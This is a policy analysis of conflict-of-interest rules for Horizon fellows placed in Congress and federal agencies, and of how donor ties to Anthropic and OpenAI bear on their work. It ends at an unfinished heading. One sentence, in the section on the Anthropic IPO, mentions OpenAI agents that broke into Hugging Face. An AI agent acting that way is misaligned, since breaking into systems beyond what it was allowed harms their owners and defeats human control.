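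The most serious restriction is section 208 of the criminal code, which bars officials from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" in which they have a financial interest. Their employer's financial interests count as their own. For an official on loan to the government, this includes the interests of the organization that lent them, so a Horizon fellow could not help an agency decide whether to give Horizon a grant.

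Inspectors general have found problems of this kind. At the Defense Department, a manager on loan from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million in purchases, of which about $11 million went to the laboratory. The office sought a waiver only after he had started. At the housing department, an official on loan from 2011 to 2014 was still deputy director of an industry nonprofit while she ran the division that developed rules for the bodies the nonprofit represented. The inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest".

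In both cases that Cui and colleagues describe, the lender or the bodies it represented had a direct stake in the official's work. Horizon does not represent AI companies, and section 208 does not attribute a donor's interests to a fellow merely because the donor funds the fellow's employer. Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic would therefore not disqualify a Horizon fellow from working on a matter that affected Anthropic, but the fellow's own shares might.

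The restriction also applies only to matters that focus on specific people or organisations, or on a small and identifiable class of them, and not to broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. It might cover a reporting duty for the few companies that train the largest models, but it probably would not cover a national AI strategy.

A separate rule on impartiality, section 2635.502 of the federal regulations, covers relationships as well as money. Unless their agency authorises them to take part, officials should generally stay out of a matter if one of the parties is an organisation they worked for in the past year and a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. This would cover a recent OpenAI employee handling a contract with OpenAI. Officials can use the same procedure to raise concerns about other relationships, so a fellow could use it to tell an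 ethics lawyer about a funder. The rule does not require the fellow to find out who the funder is.

Some borrowed staff also have to report their finances. Those in designated senior positions file public reports if they expect to serve more than 60 days a year. Others may have to file confidential reports if their duties warrant it, for example if they award contracts or regulate companies without much supervision. These reports cover the fellow's own income, employers and investments. They would list Horizon by name, but not its donors or what those donors own.

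### An incomplete count

The government does not know how many people its agencies have borrowed. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered four agencies that seemed likely to use the Act often: the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA and the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. Borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at each. The agencies usually found them through existing relationships instead of advertising, much as Jason Matheny brought in Buchanan.

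GAO then compared the agencies' own figures with OPM's personnel database. The Energy Department reported 53 people on loan from outside the government between October 2015 and June 2019, but the database showed only one. OPM required agencies to report people who received temporary federal appointments, but not people on detail, who remain employees of the lending organization. All four agencies borrowed staff only on detail, so none of those staff had to appear in the database. When GAO asked for the total across the government, OPM could not provide it.

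The individual agencies mostly kept accurate records, though the Defense Department could not say whether some of its components had any borrowed staff. GAO found that the four agencies checked borrowed staff for financial conflicts the same way they checked permanent employees. The failure GAO documented was therefore in the central count of borrowed staff, and it does not show that agencies neglected to vet anyone.

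OPM once had far more information because, according to Cui and colleagues, in the late 1970s it required a copy of every agreement and decided for itself which organisations could lend staff. By 1989 it had two full-time positions to oversee the programme. Since 1997, agencies have certified the lenders themselves and no longer need to send OPM their agreements. Cui and colleagues favour wider use of the Act, which makes their account of shrinking oversight more persuasive.

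GAO recommended that OPM clarify how far borrowed staff may supervise federal employees and collect complete data on people on detail. OPM agreed to the first, and its guidance now allows borrowed staff to lead projects but not to rate or discipline employees. It refused the second, arguing that agencies already kept their own records and that new reporting would burden them and might discourage them from using the programme, as Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) reported.

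OPM still disagrees and plans no corrective action, according to its *Appendix*, a list of outstanding recommendations for its budget papers that mentions events as late as December 2025. It could act without a new law, because the regulations already require agencies to send it any reports on borrowed staff that it requests.

In 2024, Senator Cruz cited GAO's report when he asked four agencies for their agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had begun a broader review of the programme in January 2023, after Politico reported on staff Eric Schmidt was helping to fund. Both senators had to write to agencies because no central file existed.

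### How far up the chain each rule reaches

| Venue | What the rules make known | To whom | Public? | Furthest point in the chain | Beliefs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate office | Name of the payer, amount of pay, hours and dates | Office of Public Records | Yes | Placement organisation | No |
| House office | The sponsor's identity, which it should be willing to confirm in writing | Host office | No | Placement organisation | No |
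| Federal agency, under the IPA | The lender, the fellow's salary and duties, and the split of costs | Host agency | Not routinely; the Washington Examiner obtained Buchanan's papers by request | Placement organisation | No |
| Senior or highly paid posts in agencies or the Senate | The fellow's own income, past employers and investments | Ethics officials | Yes, though other agency staff may file confidential reports | Placement organisation | No |
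| Think tank | Nothing under the rules for government offices | Nobody | Depends on the think tank | None | No |

The rules require disclosure of a funder only if it pays the fellow directly, and none of these venues requires disclosure of a funder's investments. David Skaggs's complaint about intermediaries therefore applies to the rules as much as to Horizon. Host offices are free to ask for more. A chief of staff could, without anyone's permission, require a list of Horizon's main donors as a condition of taking a fellow.

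None of the forms requires people to disclose their beliefs. The closest requirement is the list of outside positions in a public financial report, but the law exempts positions in religious, social, fraternal and political organisations. Someone filing a report would have to list a recent job at a research institute on existential risk, but could probably leave out having run a university club for effective altruists. The House committee recognises that a person who offers free help to a member "may have his or her own agenda", and responds by restricting the duties an office may assign, but it does not require anyone to declare an agenda.

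## Whether a donor's mission counts as a conflict of interest

Under government ethics law, a fellow's conflicts of interest come mainly from the fellow's own finances and those of the organisation that pays the fellow. The critics of 2023 worried about funders further removed from the fellow, namely a foundation with a cause and a donor who had invested in an AI company. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the foundation's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were motivated by "pecuniary interests". He may well have been right about everyone's motives, but on the standard account, people can have a conflict of interest even when their motives are good.

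### What makes a conflict

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the standard account of conflicts of interest in 1993, writing about medicine. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* quotes his definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever a person's role obliges them to serve, such as a patient's welfare. *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions* counts the duties of public office as a primary interest. Its secondary interests include career advancement and the wish to favour family and friends, as well as money.

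A secondary interest, such as the need for an income, is not wrong in itself. A conflict of interest arises from a person's circumstances, whether or not the person gives in to it. An official who owns shares in a company she regulates has a conflict even if she rules against the company every time. Critics can therefore show that a fellow had a conflict without proving a bad motive, but this doesn't prove that the fellow gave slanted advice.

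The definition applies only to people who owe someone their judgement. A fellow owes it to the host office, and has secondary interests in the salary, a possible second term and help finding the next job. How much these matter depends on who controls them. Open Philanthropy had to agree to any renewal for the class of 2023, so those fellows had a reason not to displease it. Horizon now pays the fellows and the hosts supervise them, so the foundation can influence a fellow mostly through Horizon's need for grants.

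Horizon owes its hosts an honest account of the fellows it sends them, but it also wants to keep its donors. Its dependence on any one donor is limited for now, because its reserves at the end of 2024 would have covered nearly four years of spending at that year's rate.

The foundation and the donor, by contrast, have not promised Congress impartial advice. A foundation may openly want a policy and spend money to get it. Its staff do owe it their judgement about grants, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers the private interests that might distort that judgement. Staff who investigate grants must list relevant relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and sources of money, and update the list at least once a year. The foundation's lawyers can then require an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant.

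For those staff, the foundation's mission is the primary interest that the policy protects, but for a fellow in the Senate it can only be a secondary interest. Levine could therefore see no conflict within the foundation while critics saw one in a senator's office.

### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Politico listed most of the foundation's ties to AI companies in October 2023. Several have since ended.

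| Tie | Date | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company | 2016 | Moskovitz had stepped down as Asana's chief executive by November 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017, paid over three years | Ended; it gave the foundation no shares |
| Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, on OpenAI's board | 2017–2021 | Ended |
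| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | 2021 | A nonprofit has held the stake since early 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy on Anthropic's board | In post in October 2023 | Ended in 2024 |
| Jason Matheny of RAND, a large grantee, as a trustee of the body that appoints Anthropic directors | From September 2023 | Ended in December 2023 |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Engaged by 2017 | Karnofsky now works for Anthropic |
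| Anthropic's founders and staff as donors to Coefficient Giving | Expected from 2026 | Growing |

The OpenAI grant gave Open Philanthropy influence but no share of the profits. Open Philanthropy (2017) described it as general support of $10 million a year, in return for which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. The foundation disclosed at the time that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was then a researcher at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Anyone who read the foundation's account of the grant could learn of the family tie, but a senator's aide in 2023 is unlikely to have looked there.

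Karnofsky was still directing the foundation's AI strategy when Politico published, and for someone in that job, being married to the president of an AI company is a conflict by almost any definition. He left the foundation in 2024, and Anthropic hired him early in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser had left its board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. None of the seven directors Anthropic listed in 2026 works for the foundation. Matheny gave up his trusteeship to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

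Politico missed a link between the donors and Anthropic through the company's trustees. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but one of the first was Kanika Bahl, the head of the charity Evidence Action. Moskovitz and Tuna have given that charity at least $200 million, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). Bahl has since left the trust, according to Anthropic's announcement of a successor. Evidence Action works on global health, so the link shows that the donors and trustees belonged to a small circle more than it shows a conflict of interest over AI policy.

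The Anthropic shares matter most, because someone could profit from them. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go "back into our philanthropic work". But he still owned the shares while the fellows in Politico's report served, so their main donor had a personal stake in an AI company and had only promised to give away the proceeds.

He and Tuna gave up the stake in early 2025, when it was worth about $500 million. The Washington Examiner reported that it went to "his charity" to avoid the appearance of a conflict, and Coacci reported that it went into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a November 2026 New York Times article in which Levine said the couple did not want to profit personally from selling the shares. Levine declined to name the nonprofit, whose stake would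 by then have been worth billions.

The transfer ended the couple's chance of personal profit, but some charity still gains when Anthropic's value rises. If that charity pays for AI policy work, the budget for such work depends partly on Anthropic's share price. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which charity it is. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen suspects that Moskovitz's giving is heavily exposed to the value of AI companies in any case.

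This exposure could soon grow. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls the foundation a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the foundation invites gifts from people who want to give more than $250,000 a year.

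Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That fairly describes its past, since Moskovitz and Tuna have supplied most of what it has given away. But Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. One of the foundation's grantees, Redwood Research, helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. If Anthropic's staff become major donors and the foundation keeps funding Horizon, part of a future fellow's salary could come from people whose wealth is in a company that the fellow's office regulates. That would be a closer financial link than any that Politico found in 2023.

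### Who gains from regulating the largest models

Owning shares in Anthropic gives someone a reason to want a particular AI law only if the law would change the company's value. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, argued that licensing would entrench existing monopolies and expected OpenAI and Anthropic to gain. Levine, by contrast, wrote to Politico that rules for the most powerful models would put special costs on companies that already had vast resources. He said start-ups and independent researchers would benefit because they build less dangerous systems and would be exempt.

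Raji and Levine seem to have had different competitors in mind. Levine's argument works for a start-up that builds a small medical chatbot, because it would fall below the threshold and gain slightly if its larger rivals had to pay for safety tests. Raji's works for a start-up that wants to train a model as powerful as Anthropic's and would have to pass the same tests with less money and fewer lawyers. The second start-up matters more to Anthropic's shareholders, because much of the company's value comes from how few others can match its models. So Raji probably had the better argument on licensing, although Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it.

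The companies don't necessarily gain from every rule meant to prevent catastrophe. The reporting duties in Biden's executive order cost a rich company little and shut nobody out of the market. Export controls on chips are more likely to help Anthropic, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration, on national security grounds, to keep the controls it had inherited. Some Horizon fellows worked on such controls. A critic arguing that a fellow's work could have raised the value of Moskovitz's shares would have a stronger case with export controls than with licensing.

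Companies can also want regulation and try to shape it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. The draft was stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Someone judging whether a fellow's advice helped Anthropic would need to know which version of a bill the fellow favoured, because supporting "AI regulation" could help or hurt the company.

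By late 2026 the foundation's cause and Anthropic's commercial interest had clearly diverged on how fast to build more powerful AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public, who wanted a ban on using AI to build still more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The company replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

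Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, as the critics argue, and that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He would not lose money personally from a slowdown, because he has given the shares away, but the charity that holds them would presumably have less to spend. A fellow who wanted to please him would therefore not just recommend whatever suited Anthropic. This weakens the charge that the network exists to protect the companies' profits, but not the charge that it wants to change policy.

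### Beliefs as a secondary interest

Open Philanthropy would still have wanted Congress to worry about catastrophe, and paid for people to advise Congress on AI, even if Moskovitz had never bought a share in any AI company. Medical researchers have argued for years about whether a mission like this can be a conflict of interest.

Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, think a donor's mission usually can't count as a conflict of interest. All researchers have beliefs, training and ambitions, and Bero and Grundy want to reserve the term for something narrower. They offer three rules of thumb.

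- A person could in principle get rid of a conflict of interest, as an investigator can sell shares. Nobody can get rid of their education.
- A conflict pushes judgement in a consistent direction. Studies paid for by drug or tobacco companies tend to favour the sponsor's product, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a dispute.
- A conflict can spread well beyond one person. Tobacco companies distorted a whole body of research on second-hand smoke.

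Bero and Grundy accept that relationships can create conflicts, since people predictably help their friends. Their main worry is that if everything counts as a conflict, nobody will address financial conflicts. They cite a 2005 Scottish case in which a smoker sued Imperial Tobacco. The judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the subject. They also cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration, where the agency had excluded some experts for "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency never excluded anyone for supporting a product.

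If a Senate office treated worry about an AI catastrophe as a disqualifying conflict, it would lose many of the people who have studied the risks of advanced AI. It might then rely more on experts from AI companies, who have a financial interest through their salaries and shares.

Others in medicine want to take non-financial interests more seriously. *Understanding "interests"* (2025) reports growing evidence that these interests cause problems for doctors and researchers, though it concedes that they have been studied less than money. *Beyond Money*, a paper on doctors who refuse treatments such as abortion on moral grounds, argues that convictions may be a stronger source of conflict than money. People want to keep their integrity and to be recognized by colleagues who share their beliefs. A fellow who hopes to stay in the small field of AI safety could feel both pressures.

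NICE, the British body that issues guidance on medical treatment, has applied the wider view. The categories reproduced in *Managing Conflicts of Interest* include a "personal non-pecuniary interest", such as having published an opinion on the treatment under review or holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest. If a Senate office copied the rule, a fellow who had publicly campaigned for AI licensing would have to declare that before working on a licensing bill.

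Bero and Grundy's rule about direction is weaker than it looks. Nobody can predict which way "beliefs" in general will push advice, but the same is true of "shares" until we know which company issued them. A supervisor who knows that a fellow thinks advanced AI may kill everyone can easily guess that the fellow will favour stricter rules.

Bero and Grundy's rule about spread is more useful here, because a funder can turn scattered beliefs into a pattern. One staffer who fears catastrophe may sit next to another who finds the idea silly, but Open Philanthropy advertised for people aligned with its priorities and paid for a whole class of them. Bero and Grundy call industry sponsorship a "megaphone" for the sponsor's interests, and a foundation's money can amplify its interests in the same way.

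### A funder that wants a policy and gains no money from it

Under the wider view, a fellow who shares the funder's fears has an interest to declare, regardless of who pays. So does a permanent Senate aide with the same fears, or one who is sure that the fears are nonsense and that regulation will ruin American industry. The wider view therefore treats these opinions equally, but it gives no reason to single out Horizon's fellows. It would also burden offices heavily, since nearly everyone who knows much about AI has opinions about it. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* explains that the legal scholar Marc Rodwin prefers to sort conflicts into incentives and "conflicting loyalties". An office using his categories could ask whether a fellow feels bound to Horizon or its funder as well as to the senator, which is more manageable than asking about everything the fellow believes.

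Under Bero and Grundy's narrower view, neither the fellow's fears nor the foundation's mission alone is a conflict of interest. But the fellow's salary does create one, even if the funder is purely charitable, because it is money from an organisation whose funder cares what Congress decides. The salary gives the fellow a reason to lean towards what the funder wants, whether the funder wants it for profit or for the good of humanity.

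Bero and Grundy's evidence is about commercial sponsors, so applying their rules to a foundation extends their argument, but the rules fit well. An office could remove the conflict by paying the fellow itself, whereas it couldn't remove anyone's convictions that way. The pressure is consistently towards the funder's policies, and one funder can pay for dozens of fellows. David Skaggs's comparison with AIPAC relies on the same reasoning, since AIPAC doesn't make money from American policy in the Middle East.

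The strength of this conflict depends on how much the funder can help or harm the fellow. It was substantial for the class of 2023. It is weaker for fellows on Horizon's current terms, who could annoy Coefficient Giving without losing their salary, but they might later want a job at one of the many think tanks it funds.

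## Whether the funding changes what fellows do

A conflict of interest does not show that the money changes policy, because a fellow can have a reason to lean towards the funder's views and still ignore it. A funder might tell fellows what to recommend, pay for people who already agree with it and then leave them alone, or supply free labour so that an office does more of what it already wanted to do. Horizon and the host offices have mostly denied that anyone gives fellows instructions, which is the charge with the least evidence. The case that selection and free labour matter is stronger.

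### Instructions from the funder

No published document shows Open Philanthropy or Horizon telling a fellow what to recommend, and no named witness has described it. This is some evidence that such instructions are not routine, because Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, some of them sceptical of effective altruism, and one of those fellows would probably have complained by now. But freedom of information law does not cover Congress, so reporters cannot use it to obtain a Senate office's emails. A fellow who hopes for a job at a think tank the foundation funds can also guess which recommendations the foundation would favour without being told.

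In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon's fellows in Congress appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. It cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among fellows' duties. It also cited photographs of at least two Horizon fellows, who worked for Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, inside the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators, technology executives and researchers held that September.

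The web page describes the job but doesn't report what any fellow did in it. The photographs show that the fellows had access that journalists and the public lacked. But Rounds and Heinrich were helping to lead the Senate's work on AI, so their aides had an ordinary reason to be there. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who criticised the foundation's network, also attended the forum.

### Free labour for a willing office

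A funder can affect policy without changing anyone's mind. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists help legislators who already agree with them to do more, by giving them research, political intelligence and labour. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, which makes little sense if they are trying to persuade people or buy votes.

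In their model, a legislator divides limited staff time between one issue and everything else. Lobbying adds resources without changing the legislator's preferences. Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a week and spends five of them on AI. If someone gives it 40 more hours to use as it likes, it will divide them in the same proportions, so two will go to AI and 38 to everything else.

Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because an office has to put in its own time to use the help. For instance, a lobbyist suggests an amendment, and the member tells an aide to drop other work and develop it, which helps the lobbyist's issue but may set back another.

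A fellow who works only on AI would increase the share of an office's time spent on AI much more than general help would. Even if the office in the example moved its own five hours of AI work to other subjects, AI would still get 40 hours, eight times as much as before. Offices can assign fellows to other work. By October 2023, for example, the biosecurity fellow in Senator Todd Young's office was mainly helping with the senator's role on a biotechnology commission. But Horizon recruits specialists, and most offices will want to use their expertise.

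House members can employ no more than 18 full-time permanent staff, and Irwin reported that in October 2026 none appeared to have hired anyone to work only on AI. A fellow who spends a year on AI therefore almost certainly gives a House office more AI work than the office would have paid for on its own. This supports part of the critics' complaint about attention, since a foundation that pays for AI specialists increases the congressional time spent on AI. But the office decides whether that time goes to catastrophic risks, though a fellow's interests may affect the decision.

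Hall and Deardorff predict that legislators will welcome like-minded groups that have no votes or campaign money to offer, because the groups' research and labour are still useful. This part of the theory fits a charitable foundation well. They also expect groups to concentrate on their strongest allies and on members with the most power over the agenda, which would fit the placements with senators leading on AI.

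But lobbyists choose whom to help and can stop at any time, whereas Horizon's fellows decide which offices to approach and then take direction from their host. Fellows who care about AI will tend to approach offices that care about it too, so the same pattern could arise even if the funder didn't plan it. The model also assumes that legislators can tell what a group wants, which is less certain when an office knows Horizon but not its funders. The paper is also theoretical, explaining earlier findings without presenting new data on lobbying.

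### What studies of fellows have found

*Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024) compares fellows with regular staff. Between 2017 and 2019, the researchers surveyed 68 fellows from AAAS and NOAA programmes and interviewed 42 House and Senate staff (the study's figures are from Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*). They expected fellows, who have scientific training, to use science to work out new positions more often than regular staff.

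The fellows found science easier to obtain and use, but they used it for the same purposes as staff did. In 68% of cases they used it to support a position the office already held, and in 18% to develop a new or changing one, compared with 73% and 19% for staff. More than half of the fellows said other considerations had outweighed the science. Fellows also commonly used science to develop or amend legislation, so a Horizon fellow who helped write a bill would be doing ordinary work for a fellow.

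These results fit the idea that fellows provide free labour much better than the idea that they persuade offices to adopt new policies. AI may be different, though. The people in the study worked on energy, natural resources and science, where many offices had firm positions, often along party lines. Fewer offices had settled views on AI in 2023, so an AI fellow probably had more room to shape them.

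*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) found that experienced staff substantially help House committee chairs advance legislation and also help new members, but typically do little for other members. Horizon does not require policy experience, so a first-year fellow in an ordinary member's office may add less than the extra hours suggest.

For an evaluation of TechCongress, the policy expert David Shorr interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven managers about how well fellows had contributed to their offices' work, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*. Interviews like these can show what fellows and supervisors thought of a placement, but not what the office would have done without it, so the evaluation cannot establish whether the funding changes what fellows do. The Ford Foundation, which has also funded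 TechCongress, paid for the evaluation.

### The GAIN AI Act and other work on export controls

The GAIN AI Act is one of the few bills that anyone has linked to a Horizon fellow. Senator Jim Banks introduced it in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, the Washington Examiner reported.

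Nobody has established that the fellow in Banks's office had any role in the bill. The fellow was there when the office worked on its earlier letters about Nvidia, but it is unclear from the article whether the fellow was still there when Banks's staff drafted the bill. Proof that the fellow wrote the first draft would still not show whose idea the bill was.

Banks has his own reasons for wanting such a bill. In March 2026 he described the AI race as part of a second cold war and said that "we can't let China win it" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race*, 2026). He said this seven months after introducing the bill, so it doesn't prove what he thought beforehand, but a senator with these views probably didn't need a fellow to persuade him.

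If the fellow made a difference, it was more likely by doing work that Banks already wanted done. Hall and Miler apply the idea of a subsidy to legislators who challenge government agencies. Such challenges take much effort and bring little reward, so lobbyists make them easier for legislators who share their aims. The letters about Nvidia, which raised alleged gaps in export controls, are similar work.

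The other evidence on export controls comes from Horizon's profiles of the fellows at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Bureau of Industry and Security. The committee fellow's work "supporting export controls" could have meant arguing for new controls or helping the committee with existing ones. The profiles show that both fellows worked on a subject many effective altruists care about, but not that the committee or the bureau decided anything differently because of them. Horizon publishes the profiles partly to advertise its fellows' achievements, so they are unlikely to understate a fellow's role.

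### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

Buchanan had far more influence than a typical fellow, and his case is better documented. The papers the Washington Examiner published in April 2026 show that Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, brought Buchanan in from CSET to help with AI policy. The news outlet Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China.

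The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's pay, so the White House did not get free labour. The papers, as the Examiner describes them, also do not show CSET or its funder giving him instructions. The article presents the affair as officials pushing for policies that Anthropic supported, and notes that Dustin Moskovitz had invested in the company. But the only Anthropic support it cites is a 2025 letter asking the Trump administration to keep the export controls. The letter cannot show that the company influenced Buchanan's work, because Biden had already left office when it was written.

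Buchanan replied that he had worked for his "entire career" to ensure that the United States, not China, leads in AI and that the technology is safe. He described his time in the White House as leave from his professorship. If his account is right, he already held his views on AI and China when he joined the White House, so nobody had to tell him what to think.

Selection is a more plausible explanation. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and noted that some think this gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. Open Philanthropy's money had helped to build the think tank where Buchanan directed a project, and Matheny presumably knew his work from there. The money may therefore have helped Buchanan get the White House job without changing his opinions. RAND's help with Biden's executive order is similarly ambiguous,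 because the researchers who gave it already held the views their funder favoured.

### How alike the fellows are

Raji told Politico that people in the foundation's network were "so homogenous in their ideology". If that is true of Horizon's fellows, a funder would not need to instruct them. The evidence suggests that fellows lean towards the foundation's concerns, but their views vary a good deal.

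Part of the lean probably comes from who hears about the programme. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, puts it under "Global catastrophic risks". *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* advertised it on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed the dangers of advanced AI for years. But the fellowship has also appeared on a job board at Rutgers and on Binghamton University's careers site. Horizon says it does not screen anyone for beliefs, but even then it could receive a disproportionate number of applications from people who fear catastrophe. The size of the imbalance depends on how many applicants come from each place.

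The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, which is good evidence that Horizon serves both parties. But this split is weak evidence of varied views on AI risk, because members of both parties are concerned about AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly proposed licensing for AI developers in 2023. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who was hiring his own AI specialist in October 2026, is one of the House Republicans most active on AI safety.

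The essays in which some fellows criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI are better evidence. The Examiner reports that fellows have also written against overly burdensome regulation. A source close to Horizon who had socialised with fellows said that they disagreed about export controls. The Examiner does not name the essays or say how many there are, but even a few would make it unlikely that fellows are strictly selected for their beliefs. However, think-tank fellows publish as part of their job and congressional aides seldom do, so the essays are probably least informative about the fellows in Congress, who worry critics most.

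The views of individual fellows could matter even if they try to be neutral. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior congressional aides, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors, in August 2016. They got answers from 101 aides in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. They asked each aide to estimate how many constituents supported each of five policies, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

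Aides in the survey tended to assume that voters agreed with them. The errors of aides who supported a policy differed from those of aides who opposed it by between 17 percentage points, for infrastructure spending, and 36, for background checks on gun sales. In the same way, a fellow who fears an AI catastrophe could sincerely overstate to a senator how many voters share that fear. But the survey did not cover AI or fellows, and the researchers did not measure whether aides' mistakes changed policy. They cite, however, a 2016 study by Montgomery and Nyhan, which found that members of Congress who exchange senior staff behave more alike than otherwise expected. A fellow on a one-year placement has much less authority than those staff.

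Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also report that about 45% of senior aides had changed their thinking on a policy after speaking with a group that gave money to their member's campaign. Because few aides would admit this directly, the researchers gave half of them a list of four kinds of people who might have given them a new perspective, and the other half the same list plus campaign donors. Aides said how many applied, but not which ones. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, and the 45% estimate is the difference between them. The standard error is 27 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to about 98%. This is weak evidence about campaign donors, and weaker still about Horizon, which supplies staff rather than campaign money.

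Former fellows have gone on to work in diplomacy, defence and a national commission on biotechnology, according to Binghamton University. When a host offers a fellow a permanent job, it offers to pay for work it had been getting free, which suggests that it valued the work and did not think the fellow was serving someone else. But Horizon's figure of over 90% covers all full-time jobs in policy and government, so it may include jobs at think tanks that the same foundation funds.

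It is also unclear how many of the fellows would have entered government anyway. Founders Pledge reported that all the fellows it described planned to stay in public service, but people who apply for a policy fellowship usually want a policy career. Comparing fellows with similarly qualified applicants who were rejected would better show the fellowship's effect.

### Data that would separate the explanations

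Researchers could learn much more from records that Horizon probably already has.

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, or fear of displeasing the funder | Fellows stay closer to the funder's views when it has more power over their jobs | Messages between funders, Horizon and fellows; a comparison of the class of 2023, whose renewals needed Open Philanthropy's consent, with later classes |
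| Selection | Successful applicants already agree with the funder more than equally qualified people who did not get a place | The full applicant pool, with an anonymous survey of views before selection |
| Free labour | Host offices do more work on AI, mostly in support of positions they already held | Bills, letters and hearing questions from before, during and after a placement, in host offices and similar offices |

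Repeating the anonymous survey after training and again at the end of the placement would also show whether and when fellows' views changed. A shift during training would suggest Horizon's influence, while a shift during the placement might come from the host office.

The hardest part of measuring a fellow's effect is finding similar offices without fellows. Offices that ask for an AI fellow already care about AI, so comparing them with all other offices would exaggerate the effect. Horizon's matching process offers a better comparison. Most fellows receive several offers, so every year some offices try to get a fellow and fail. Researchers could compare those offices' later work on AI with that of the offices the fellows chose.

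Even this comparison would have problems, because an office that lost a Horizon fellow might take one from another programme. Outsiders could miss this in the House, which has no way of tracking who pays for fellows or how often, according to POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. With just 15 congressional placements and 15 comparison offices, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, enough to make an average office busier on AI than five-sixths of the others. Horizon's 2026 class of 35 would help only if many of its fellows went to Congress.

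## What disclosure achieves and what other safeguards add

Host offices must choose safeguards without knowing how much outside funding changes a fellow's work. Most proposals start with disclosure, on the theory that a senator who knows who pays a fellow will allow for the funder's possible influence when reading the fellow's advice. Experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest suggest that people do this badly, and that disclosure can leave them worse off. But the people in these experiments were students, passers-by and hypothetical patients, and a Senate office differs from them in ways that mostly make disclosure more likely to help.

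### Advice about jars of coins

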